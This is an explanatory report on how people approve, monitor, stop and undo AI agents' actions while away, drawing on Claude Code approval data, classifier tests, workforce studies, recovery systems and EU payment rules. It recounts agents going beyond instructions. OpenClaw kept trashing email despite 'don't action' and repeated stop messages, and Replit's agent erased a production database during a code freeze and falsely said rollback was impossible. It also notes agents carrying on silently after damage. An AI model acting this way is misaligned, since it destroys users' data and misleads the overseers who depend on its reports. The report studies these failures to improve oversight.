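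*Omo* (2026) describes a planned experiment that comes closer to the manager's situation. Participants will learn several small software projects, leave, and return after a short break and again the next day. They will find that an agent has asked a question, made an incomplete fix or changed something unexpected. A return will count as successful only if the person can state the original goal, explain what has changed and give a suitable next instruction. The manager who approved 480 dollars at 19:30 could not have explained what had changed, even if they remembered the customer's complaint perfectly, and so would have failed.

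## What records from deployed agents show about approvers

Records from agents in everyday use cover far more approvals than any experiment, but they usually show only what people decided, not whether they were right. The largest published set comes from Claude Code, the coding agent whose paid testers approved most dangerous commands. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93%. Neither article explains how the company calculated its figure, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean users became less careful.

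### What a 97% approval rate can hide

The high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that many users approve by reflex, though Anthropic takes it as a sign of this and may well be right. Most prompts concern harmless commands, which a careful person would also approve. OpenAI's reviewing agent, which is not subject to boredom, approved 99% of the requests in the company's snapshot.

The share of requests that a reviewer refuses is

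b × c + (1 − b) × f

where b is the share of requests that are bad, c is the catch rate, and f is the share of good requests that the reviewer refuses by mistake. Very different reviewers can arrive at the same total, as three invented ones show.

| Bad requests, as a share of all | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | All requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| 10% | 30% | 0% | 97% |
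| 1% | 14% | 2.9% | 97% |

The reviewer in the top row makes no mistakes. The one in the bottom row catches bad requests about as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, and nearly all the requests this reviewer refuses are fine. To tell the two reviewers apart, a company has to know which requests were bad, and an approval log doesn't normally record that.

### Why users reject more plans

Claude Code can also present its whole plan before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans. People evidently push back when a question seems worth their time, which is an argument for asking fewer, larger questions.

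The gap between 3% and 39% makes that argument look stronger than it is. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design. A plan also covers many actions. If users refused each prompt independently with a 3% chance, they would refuse at least one prompt in 39% of tasks with 16 prompts (1 − 0.97^16). Users might therefore object to about the same share of tasks under either arrangement.

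Still, the plan takes one decision instead of 16, and the user usually makes it at the start, which suits someone about to leave the desk. But the agent may depart from the plan or later learn something the plan didn't allow for. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that developers tend to treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. The shop's manager could have approved a plan at 09:00 to check for earlier refunds and then refund faulty orders. The agent could have followed it exactly at 14:00 and still overpaid at 19:30.

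### Users who turn the prompts off

Many people no longer see some of the permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let it run certain shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, without asking. Most of these rules were broad. Anthropic says 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed a general tool such as Python to run whatever code the agent wrote, which has nearly the same effect. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

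The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that users' rules had not already approved. People tend to write rules for commands they always approve, so the remaining prompts should be more doubtful. That users still approved nearly all of them is better evidence of habit than the raw approval rate alone, though some of these prompts may have been routine, because a rule written for one project may not apply in the next.

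Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the figures behind the more hopeful view that oversight changes form as users gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action through automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting 5% of turns to interrupting around 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.

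Users did not always interrupt because they had caught a mistake. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, so most of these users were close to their screens.

The same study covered nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these estimates from limited context, and they don't show whether the person was watching, answering a phone or reading a report the next day.

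### A classifier that answers for the user

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have started in auto mode, in which the automated classifier handles most approvals in place of the user. Fixed rules apply first, allowing the agent to read files, and to edit files inside the project, without a check. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, which makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking. If that decision is to block, the classifier reviews the action again, with reasoning, before making a final decision.

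In March, Anthropic tested both steps on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own employees' sessions. The quick step alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, while the two together blocked 0.4%. Together they also missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to the action. A user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The longer a user is away, the more actions depend on an old instruction like this one.

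The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes tool results because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. In the shop's case, the colleague's partial refund would appear only in the result of an order lookup, so the classifier would receive a reasonable instruction and a matching payment with no sign of the earlier refund. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts directly, including whether a project has unsaved changes before a command that could discard them. A shop would need to supply the current refund total in the same way.

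When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the run if it has no interface for asking a person. An absent user is therefore most likely to hear from the agent after it has repeatedly tried actions classified as dangerous, which are hard to judge from a phone.

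Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers depend on). In late October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on three of its plans, although the published safety tests cover only Claude Code.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It had an AI model grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The model rated how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Harm at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic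 tested.

This fits the experiment with paid testers but is weaker evidence. Users had to opt in to auto mode at that time, and those who did may have been more skilled or working on different projects. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. An AI model graded the harm, and if it interprets a user's consent the same way the classifier does, it could miss the classifier's mistakes.

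The gap could come entirely from which sessions were flagged. Suppose that six in every 1,000 sessions contain serious harm in both modes, and that the safety systems flag all six. If they flag 95 of every 1,000 manual sessions in total and 250 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm is 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto mode. Nothing in the article suggests that this happened, and a bias in the other direction would mean that auto mode did better than the figures show. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

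It is also unclear how many of the harmful actions in the manual sessions a person approved. Nearly half of users had rules allowing shell commands, so some of the damage may have come from commands that nobody saw. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, which may explain part of its advantage.

### What people report after an agent damages their files

The 290 public reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* support the idea that many approvals never happen. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically, and 31 involved uninformative prompts; six involved both. In one example of a poor prompt, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, and Codex requested approval for a script of several chained commands, with an option not to ask again about one of them.

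The approver was rarely the only problem. The model contributed to the problem in 168 reports, and the surrounding software contributed in 218. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label the full set and reviewed its work.

The reports span February 2024 to March 2026, and 205 of them are issues that people posted on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Someone who refuses a dangerous command has little reason to post about it, so the reports can't show how often users catch such commands or how often agents cause damage. Where the report made it clear, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately and another 10% noticed it later. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong, so an absent user shouldn't expect the agent to report the harm.

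### Remote approval at Nuro

Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, built a prototype that is one of the few documented systems for approving an agent's actions remotely. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Nuro's engineers disliked watching for prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to skip permission checks altogether. The prototype sent each pending action to a small AI model, which approved the 90% that were routine. Sensitive actions went to Slack for a person to review.

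Zhou shelved the prototype when Anthropic released auto mode, and Vorwerck gives no figures for how quickly people answered on Slack or what they refused. Given the 90% figure, the system might not have suited long runs. If one action in ten needs a person, and the agent stops until it gets an answer, it completes only about nine actions on average before its first wait. Zhou has since started an agent at 22:00 that worked until 05:00, and found three proposed code changes in the morning. With the Slack system, that agent could have spent most of the night waiting for Zhou to answer.

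Engineers at Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands in advance, and Zhou approves each action by hand when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, an engineering manager stops auto mode from approving messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, checks every action himself when working on production systems. All three now rely mostly on rules written beforehand and checks of finished work, and keep live approval for a few kinds of action. Anthropic published these accounts to promote auto mode, so companies that had trouble with it are unlikely to appear.

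### How long agents wait for people

No public figures seem to exist for how long absent approvers take to answer, or how many requests expire before they do. The closest substitute is data on idle agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (2026) that agents at Anthropic spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input. The figure comes from the company's study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026).

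At that rate, an agent that works for an hour would wait another four hours for human input. But "human input" can mean a new instruction as well as an approval. Neely (2026) points out in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)* that the measure also counts a person going home for the night as a bottleneck. Agents can be slow even when they don't have to wait for a person. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a 14.6-hour run in which another agent approved the plans, and the model was working for only 26% of that time.

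*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) cites the workforce study's estimates of how long people would need to read a week's output from their own agents at 250 words a minute. Marketing staff would need 12 hours, finance staff 43, and engineers and researchers 424, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Nobody needs to read all of this output, but an approver who was away can't expect to catch up by doing so.

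Approvers also have to choose which requests to answer first. One engineer complained that agents make trivial requests sound as urgent as serious ones. Hochstein attributes this to agents' poor understanding of what the person is doing and when to interrupt. When the approver is absent, an urgent request may sit unread among trivial ones.

Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as building tools to monitor their agents. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions. Some employees have set up an agent to sort the requests from their other agents. This could shorten the list of requests, but it adds another system that can hide something important.

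### How a company can tell whether approvers read

Neely asks how an organisation would know that the person who approved an action had read the request. Mitchell and colleagues collect several methods, most of them from research on automation and on how people use computers. They argue for these methods in a position paper and do not test them on people who approve agents' actions.

| What to measure | Warning sign | What else could explain it |
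|---|---|---|
| Override rate | The approver refuses less and less | The agent has improved |
| Decision time | Reviews get shorter, or take no longer when requests are complex | The approver has learned what to look for |
| Requests for more information | The approver asks for no more when the stakes rise | The request already contains enough |
| Planted errors | The approver misses a mistake that the company put there | The mistake was unrealistic or too subtle |
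| Later audits | A second reviewer disagrees with past approvals | The second reviewer knows how things turned out |

Mitchell and colleagues describe the third of these as their own new proposal. Another proposal is to check whether the agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as the approver tires. They worry that developers may train agents on approvals, which would reward whatever gets a tired person to agree.

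It takes a long time to learn anything about one person from their override rate. A manager who gets 20 requests a week and refuses 3% of them will refuse about six requests over ten weeks. If the manager started refusing half as many, the number would fall to three, which could easily be chance.

Decision times are quicker to collect but misleading when the approver was away. If a log records only when the shop's software notified the manager and when the manager answered, the time between them is five and a half hours, which looks like long deliberation. The software also has to record when the manager opened the request. If the manager opened it four seconds before approving it, they can't have read much, because volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took a median of 16 seconds with even the shortest prompt.

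Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, are the most direct test because the company knows the right answer. The shop could send the manager refund requests for orders that never existed, with payment disabled, and count how often the manager refuses them. If an approver misses one, the company can give them a break, a different task or retraining.

Measuring a catch rate reliably also takes time. If a manager catches six of ten planted errors, the 95% interval for the true catch rate runs from 31% to 83%. With 60 caught out of 100, it narrows to between 50% and 69%, so a small shop would do better to pool the results of all its managers. Planting more errors gives an answer sooner but makes bad requests more common. Research on rare targets suggests that this may keep managers alert, so they would catch a larger share of errors during the test than they did before it.

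The kind of error also affects what the test measures. A refund to the wrong customer tests whether the manager reads the request. To test for stale approvals, the shop would have to add a partial refund to a dummy order after sending the request. A miss in that test would point to a fault in the request rather than the manager.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and a company could use the data to judge employees' performance. People can also learn to satisfy the measure. A manager who knows that quick approvals look careless can leave the request open for a minute while reading something else.

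Other proposals change who approves actions. Rotation moves people between tasks, or has them do the same task with and without AI, so that they stay alert and keep their skills. Shifts divide the oversight of long-running work among several people. Separation of roles prevents anyone who gains from an approval from making the decision, such as a manager whose bonus depends on closing complaints quickly. Mitchell and colleagues argue that measures like rotation and separate roles keep working even when an approver's judgement has declined, because they don't depend on the approver noticing the decline. This is plausible, but they don't measure how much any of these proposals would help approvers catch problems in agents' actions.

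Shifts look the most useful for absent approvers, because a manager on duty could answer the refund request at 14:10, two hours before the colleague's partial refund. But each handover loses some context, and an approver with no stake in the sale may not know the shop's customers as well as the absent approver does, or may never have dealt with this one.

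## Incidents that tested whether people could stop or undo an agent's actions

An approver can refuse an action only if the agent asks first. In two well-documented incidents, agents acted without permission after people had told them not to. People could then try an override, which stops an action before it is complete, or a reversal, which undoes its effect. An override from a phone failed in one incident, but a reversal worked in the other, although the agent had said it was impossible.

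### Four messages from a phone

Summer Yue directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. She ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini and sent it instructions over WhatsApp. The agent had handled a small test inbox well for weeks. In February 2026 she asked it to look at her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about what followed, with a screenshot of the chat.

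The agent started trashing old emails. At 18:00 Yue asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, but it carried on. Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini. She killed all the running processes there, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. By then the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

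OpenClaw had an emergency stop that worked from a chat app, but users could trigger it only with the command "/stop" or one of six words (stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt), and the word had to be the whole message. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change from the days after the incident, includes this earlier list. OpenClaw (2026) then released a version with many more phrases.

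| Time | Yue's message | Stops a run under the old list? | Under the new list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | A question about what the agent was doing | No | No |
| 18:01 | "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
| 18:02 | "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| 18:03 | "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |

If Yue's copy used the old list, which seems likely from the dates, the word "stop" would have worked, but none of the messages she sent could have. Strict matching keeps an agent from abandoning its work over a message like "stop the newsletter", but someone watching their email disappear is unlikely to remember the exact phrase. Under the default settings described in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, a message that isn't a stop phrase goes to the model as guidance for the work in progress, and the model can ignore it like any other instruction.

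Yue attributed the missing confirmation to the size of her inbox, which she said triggered compaction of the agent's working record and caused her instruction to be lost. She wasn't certain, because she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files and said she might have missed one. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Landymore quotes this exchange in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*. The reply doesn't show whether the instruction had been lost, because her question had just reminded the agent of it.

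The commands in the screenshot were for Gmail, which keeps trashed messages for 30 days, according to Google's *Gmail messages are missing*. So Yue could probably restore most of what she lost, though neither Landymore nor Windows Central reports how much she got back.

### A rollback that the agent had ruled out

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent part of July 2025 building an app with Replit's coding agent. AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) records that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. After nine days, he ordered a code freeze. When he returned, the agent had erased the database, according to an article reposted in the University of Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196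 company profiles.

Lemkin was in a similar position to an absent approver, because he learned of the deletion only when he came back. He asked the agent about recovery, and it told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false. LatestLY reproduces his post of 18 July, in which he reported that the rollback had worked after all. (Accounts differ on the details, and Fortune (2025) has him recovering the data manually.)

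Replit had already written in its guide, which The Stack quotes, that a rollback returns the app to an earlier checkpoint, "as well as any database changes". Lemkin had relied on the agent that caused the damage to tell him whether he could repair it. A notice to an absent user should therefore take its recovery options from the platform rather than from the agent's description.

A rollback of this kind also discards everything done since the checkpoint, including the user's own edits, so the longer people wait, the more work they lose. Someone who returns within ten minutes loses little, but someone who returns after a weekend may have to choose between recovering the deleted data and keeping two days of good work by colleagues.

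### What a few cases can establish

The two incidents don't show how often agents fail this way, because nobody knows how many times OpenClaw has sorted an inbox without trouble or how many Replit users have ordered a freeze that the agent obeyed. Two such deletions would be far more alarming in 10,000 runs than in a billion.

Famous cases are also unusual. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that Yue's post drew nearly 10 million views, and her job surely helped it spread. A user who typed "stop" at 18:01 and saved the inbox would have had little to post about. Such near misses would be the best evidence that overrides work, but they mostly go unreported.

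The details come largely from the people affected and from agents' statements about themselves, which were unreliable in both cases. However, people can check some of the causes without knowing how common they are. For example, OpenClaw's list of stop words is public code, so anyone can confirm that it wouldn't have matched Yue's messages.

### A request to ask first and a gate that makes the agent ask

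Yue and Lemkin had each given their agent a natural-language instruction, which works only if the model still has it in context and acts on it. Better memory would help only when the instruction has been lost. Among the 290 public reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 28 involve an instruction that had dropped out of the agent's context, and 38 involve one that the model ignored.

A gate outside the model, such as a framework's pause before a tool call, works even if the rule is no longer in the model's context. After the incident, Yue's agent told her it had saved a hard rule to its memory to show a plan and get approval before acting, but that rule is still an instruction to the model. Replit, by contrast, began to separate the development database from the one that serves customers. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development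 database, so a mistaken command there wouldn't directly change the live data.

Yan, who ran the experiment on standing rules, also built a gate, a proxy program that sits between the agent and its tools. An AI classifier reads each tool's description and labels what the tool can do, such as spend money or delete something. When the agent calls a tool, the proxy applies the user's rule for that label before passing the call on. If several rules apply, the proxy applies the strictest, and if the classifier's label is uncertain, it prompts the user.

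This still depends on correct labels. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to develop the classifier, its full set of action labels matched the human labels for 69 tools, and its main label matched for 90. Yan had deliberately included ambiguous tools, so accuracy may be higher in everyday use. The classifier also reads only the tool's description, which a malicious supplier could falsify.

An agent may also be able to get around a limit on one tool by using another. In 77 of the 290 reports, a limit on a built-in tool didn't apply to the shell, where the agent could run a command with the same effect. Yue's agent was managing her email with terminal commands, so restricting a "delete email" tool would not have stopped it. It would be more reliable to restrict access at the email account itself, with a login that lets the agent read messages but not delete them.

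Users can also turn off a safeguard and forget to turn it back on. In one of the 290 reports, a user turned off delete protection in Cursor, a coding tool, so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The protection had worked as designed until the user turned it off, but it could only be fully on or fully off. A permission to delete only the duplicates would have ended when the cleanup was finished.

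### Why a stop command works poorly at a distance

Yue noticed the problem within minutes because the agent's commands were appearing in her chat, and she was close enough to run to the computer. The shop's manager would have neither advantage on a train. Even a perfect list of stop words wouldn't help until the manager learned that something was wrong.

The stop command then has to reach everything the agent has started. In OpenClaw, "/stop" ends the current run, clears the follow-up messages waiting in that session and stops any sub-agents that the agent launched to do part of the work. Background programs can need a separate command. According to OpenClaw's guide, users end such a program by asking the agent to do it and giving the program's session identifier, which is awkward for someone on a phone who has just lost confidence in the agent.

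Stopping an agent doesn't stop some of the actions it has already started. *Panic Stop*, the guide to a similar feature in another agent, GoClaw, lists network requests already sent as one of the feature's limitations. If the shop's agent has sent the 480 dollars to the payment company, stopping the agent doesn't cancel the payment.

A successful stop can also leave work half done. Suppose the agent marks the order as refunded before sending the money. If the manager stops it between the two steps, the shop's records show a refund that the customer never received, and the next person to check will probably believe the records. The software can reduce this risk by treating the two steps as one, so that it completes both or neither.

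Delay also limits an override much more than a reversal. An agent that trashes 100 emails a minute would empty an inbox of 2,000 in 20 minutes, so a stop command after five and a half hours would save nothing. But the user would still have more than 29 days to restore the emails from Gmail's trash. A longer recovery period therefore helps someone who often answers late more than a faster stop button does.

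### Restorable, compensable and irreversible actions

How much a late answer costs depends on what kind of action the agent took.

| Kind of action | Example | What someone can do later | When it is too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restorable | The agent overwrites a file that has a snapshot | Bring back the saved copy | When the snapshot expires |
| Compensable | The shop refunds a customer 120 dollars too much | Ask the customer to return the money | When the customer refuses or has spent it |
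| Irreversible | The agent sends a password to a stranger | Change the password, which limits further damage | As soon as the stranger reads it |

An action can become harder to undo after the agent takes it. A trashed email can be restored for 30 days, but if the agent also empties the trash, the email is permanently deleted right away. A file without a backup can't be restored at all. Among public reports of agents damaging files where the outcome was known, 31% of users could recover their data easily, 29% could recover it only with substantial effort, and 40% permanently lost some or all of it. People who recover their data easily are probably less likely to file a report, so the true share of permanent losses may be lower.

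The boundaries between the classes are also debatable. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same three classes but counts a completed financial settlement as irreversible. This is right in the sense that the shop can't cancel the payment by itself. For the manager, though, a customer who will probably return 120 dollars is a very different problem from a leaked password. Payment rules can also give the payer a right to a refund. A useful label would state who has to cooperate to undo the action, and by when.

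### Letting the agent work on staged files

If a system can hold or undo an agent's changes cheaply, the agent doesn't have to wait for a person before each one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents such a system for files, called YoloFS. It works as follows:

1. The agent sees what looks like the ordinary disk. When it changes a file, YoloFS saves the new version in a separate store and leaves the original alone. This is called staging.
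2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another way. YoloFS keeps the abandoned version too, so a user can still see what went wrong.
4. At the end, the user reviews the overall changes and either commits them to the real disk or discards them. The agent can't commit its own work.

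The researchers tested this on 11 routine jobs in which a command secretly did damage. One was a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten jobs and asked the user in the eleventh. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the damage as part of the job. For example, a deployment script copied the source files to a new folder and deleted the originals. The originals were still safe on the real disk because nobody had committed the changes.

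The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so unexpected changes were easier to spot than they would be in a real project. No person reviewed the three remaining jobs either. An absent user would have to catch these cases, which are difficult because the damage looks reasonable. Still, the user would be judging a list of deleted files instead of a command whose effect is hidden, and could take until the next morning to decide without delaying the agent or losing anything.

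On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded about as often with YoloFS as without it (99% and 98%), with fewer user interactions per task (0.4 compared with 0.9). An automated program answered the prompts, so the interaction counts measure how often prompts appeared, not how well people would respond to them.

Staged work, like any other request, can become outdated while it waits for approval. If a colleague edits the same file in the meantime, committing the agent's version could overwrite the colleague's changes, so the software should compare the two versions before it commits. Staging on a disk also can't delay an email or a payment, because those take effect elsewhere.

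For those, a business can delay the commitment. The shop's agent could schedule the refund for 09:00 the next day and let any member of staff cancel or correct it until then. The colleague who paid 120 dollars at 16:10 would have had nearly 17 hours to notice the pending 480-dollar refund. But a scheduled refund goes out unless somebody objects, whereas a staged change waits until somebody accepts it. An absent manager who never looks at the refund has in effect approved it, so the software still needs to check the order again at 09:00.

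### Recovery across several apps

Files on one computer are the easy case because a single program controls them all. Yang and colleagues built TaskVM for agents that work in several apps by clicking and typing as a person would. The user states what should change and what must stay the same. To postpone a meeting, for instance, the agent should change the calendar and the team announcement but not a flight booking. A separate AI verifier then checks both conditions in new screenshots, so the agent's own report isn't enough to close the task.

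TaskVM also discards actions that the agent prepared before the user stepped in to edit the task. It raises a counter each time the user pauses the work and makes an edit, then rejects any proposed action that the agent prepared under an old number. It can't recall actions that the agent has already carried out. When the user asks for a rollback, TaskVM previews which steps it can restore or offset and marks those it can't.

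In an automated test of 36 tasks, TaskVM met every requirement in 21, compared with 18 and 17 for two ordinary agents using the same model. It stopped where it should in all 36 tasks. It also restored the earlier state in four of the six tasks that required it. The ordinary agents restored nothing because they had no restore function, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well TaskVM's works. TaskVM took 2.2 times as long as the simpler of the two agents. The delay would hardly matter to someone who is away for five hours, though it would annoy someone watching.

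Yang and colleagues then had 37 people supervise replayed agent runs, using both TaskVM and an ordinary chat window. With TaskVM, people felt better able to correct and redirect the agent (5.56 out of 7, compared with 4.63), and 11 of them used rollback, compared with two in the chat. But their corrections achieved the required result equally often, in 18 of 35 scored attempts with each interface. Yang and colleagues treat the equal scores only as a check that neither interface gave people easier chances to intervene, but the study still gives no evidence that feeling more in control led to better corrections. Participants were present throughout, so the study did not test whether a person could return hours later and choose the right point to roll back to.

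In a harder set of 18 tests, TaskVM's only failure was a rollback that a timing conflict blocked. An undo button may not work when an absent user needs it, so a business should test it before relying on it.

Rolling back changes can't make a disclosed secret private again, so YoloFS treats reading a secret differently from changing a file. If a command tries to open a private login key, YoloFS pauses the command and asks the user. If the user doesn't answer in time, it denies access. The key stays private, but any work that needs it has to wait until the user is back.

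## Payments an agent makes while the payer is absent

Unlike a file change, which can be held on a staging disk, a payment usually takes effect at someone else's bank. Payment rules therefore specify in unusual detail what a payer must see before approving, who bears the loss when something goes wrong, and how to get money back.

Suppose a shopper tells an agent on Monday, "Buy this coat if it falls below $100 this week." The coat costs $140. On Thursday, while the shopper is at work, the price falls to $95. The agent can ask for approval then or rely on the authority the shopper gave on Monday.

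### Approval for one amount and one payee

EU law requires strong customer authentication for most online payments. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* explains that the payer must prove their identity with two independent elements, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and must know the amount and the payee. Under a rule called dynamic linking, the code that authenticates a remote payment must also be "specific to the amount and the payee", according to a commentary from the legal publisher Chambers. If either changes, the code is no longer valid. A question submitted to the European Banking Authority cites Article 5 of a 2018 regulation as the source of the rule.

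Dynamic linking works well at a distance because a bank can show the amount and the payee on a phone, through its own app or a standard such as CIBA. It also stops some outdated approvals from being used. If the shopper approves 95 dollars at 19:30 and the price has gone back up to 110, the code won't authorise the higher payment. But the code would still work if the shop had stopped accepting returns that afternoon.

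The rule works badly when the payer gives authority in advance. On Monday nobody knows the final price, so the bank can't show it to the shopper or produce a code for it. The law firm Osborne Clarke says that what counts as valid authorisation by an agent is still an open question in Europe, and it expects disputes over whether the user agreed to the specific payee, amount and timing.

### What the new EU rules say

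The EU is about to replace these rules with a Payment Services Regulation. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to none. A parliamentary committee approved the text on 1 December, and *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) reports that the final vote is due on 14 December. The regulation applies 21 months after it enters into force, so it probably won't apply before late 2028.

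The agreed text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) distinguishes payments by who starts them. Article 85 requires strong authentication when the payer places an order, but exempts payments that the payee starts without any involvement of the payer, such as a subscription charge. Setting up the payee's authority to start these payments still requires strong authentication if the payer does it remotely and a bank or other payment provider is involved.

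Neither provision mentions AI agents. The shopper's agent acts for the payer, so its purchase looks like an order from the payer, and the shopper would have to return on Thursday to authenticate it. The coat shop could avoid this by offering to charge the shopper's card itself when the price falls. The shopper would then authenticate only once, on Monday, but would depend on the shop's software instead of their own agent.

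Under the EU's current payments directive, a payer has eight weeks to claim a refund for a payment that the payee started, if the authorisation didn't state an exact amount and the charge was higher than the payer could reasonably have expected. A 95-dollar charge under a 100-dollar limit wouldn't qualify, even if the agent bought the wrong coat.

The new regulation also lets customers set spending limits for each payment method. By default, an increase made by app or phone takes effect only after four hours. The delay is meant to hinder fraudsters, but it would also give a shopper time to reconsider an increase that an agent had asked for.

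### What the payer signs under AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to make authority granted in advance verifiable. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says that FIDO's working groups will continue to develop it.

AP2 uses mandates, which are signed, machine-readable records of what a payer has authorised an agent to buy and within what limits. In descriptions of the first version, an Intent Mandate records the user's instructions and a Cart Mandate records the specific purchase. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a Checkout Mandate for what the agent buys and a Payment Mandate for how it pays. Each can be open, meaning it contains limits, or closed, meaning it covers one final order.

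In the "human present" flow, the payer sees the final order and signs both closed mandates. The payer only has to be available to approve the order, so the name is slightly misleading. A shopper who approves the 95-dollar coat on a phone at 19:30 counts as present, even though they never saw the agent's search.

The "human not present" flow works as follows:

1. On Monday, the agent repeats back what it thinks the shopper wants. The shopper confirms it with a fingerprint or similar check on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code and not on a language model.
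2. The shopper authorises open mandates containing the limits and the agent's public key, which ties the mandates to that agent.
3. On Thursday, the shop sends a signed order for the coat at 95 dollars. The agent creates closed mandates for that order and signs them with its own key.
4. The shop checks the Checkout Mandate. The credential provider, which supplies the card details, checks the Payment Mandate, as does the card network if it is involved. The shop's payment processor checks that the card details are valid for this order.

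These checks must run in ordinary code even if a company uses an AI agent for the rest of its work. The split also helps with privacy because the price cap is in the Payment Mandate, so the shop doesn't need to learn that the shopper would have paid $99.99.

### Which mistakes the limits catch

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines limits on the amount, payees, payment method and payment date. A payer can also allow repeat payments, with a cap on their number and total. On the checkout side, the payments company Eco lists limits on merchants and acceptable items.

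For the coat, the price cap would be 9,999, because AP2 amounts are in cents. However, the specification's example sets this limit at 100.50, which isn't a whole number of cents, so developers should test the cap before relying on it. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish. Its sample mandate lasts one hour, but the coat mandate has to last until Sunday night.

| What happens | Do the limits catch it? | Why |
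|---|---|---|
| Delivery brings the total to 107 dollars | Yes | The cap applies to the whole payment |
| The agent tries to buy from a shop the shopper doesn't know | Yes, if the shopper named the allowed shops | The payee isn't on the list |
| The price falls the following Tuesday | Yes | The mandate has expired |
| The agent orders a large instead of a medium | Only if the mandate specifies the size | The shop compares the order with the acceptable items |
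| The sale is final, with no returns | No | None of the standard payment limits covers refund terms |
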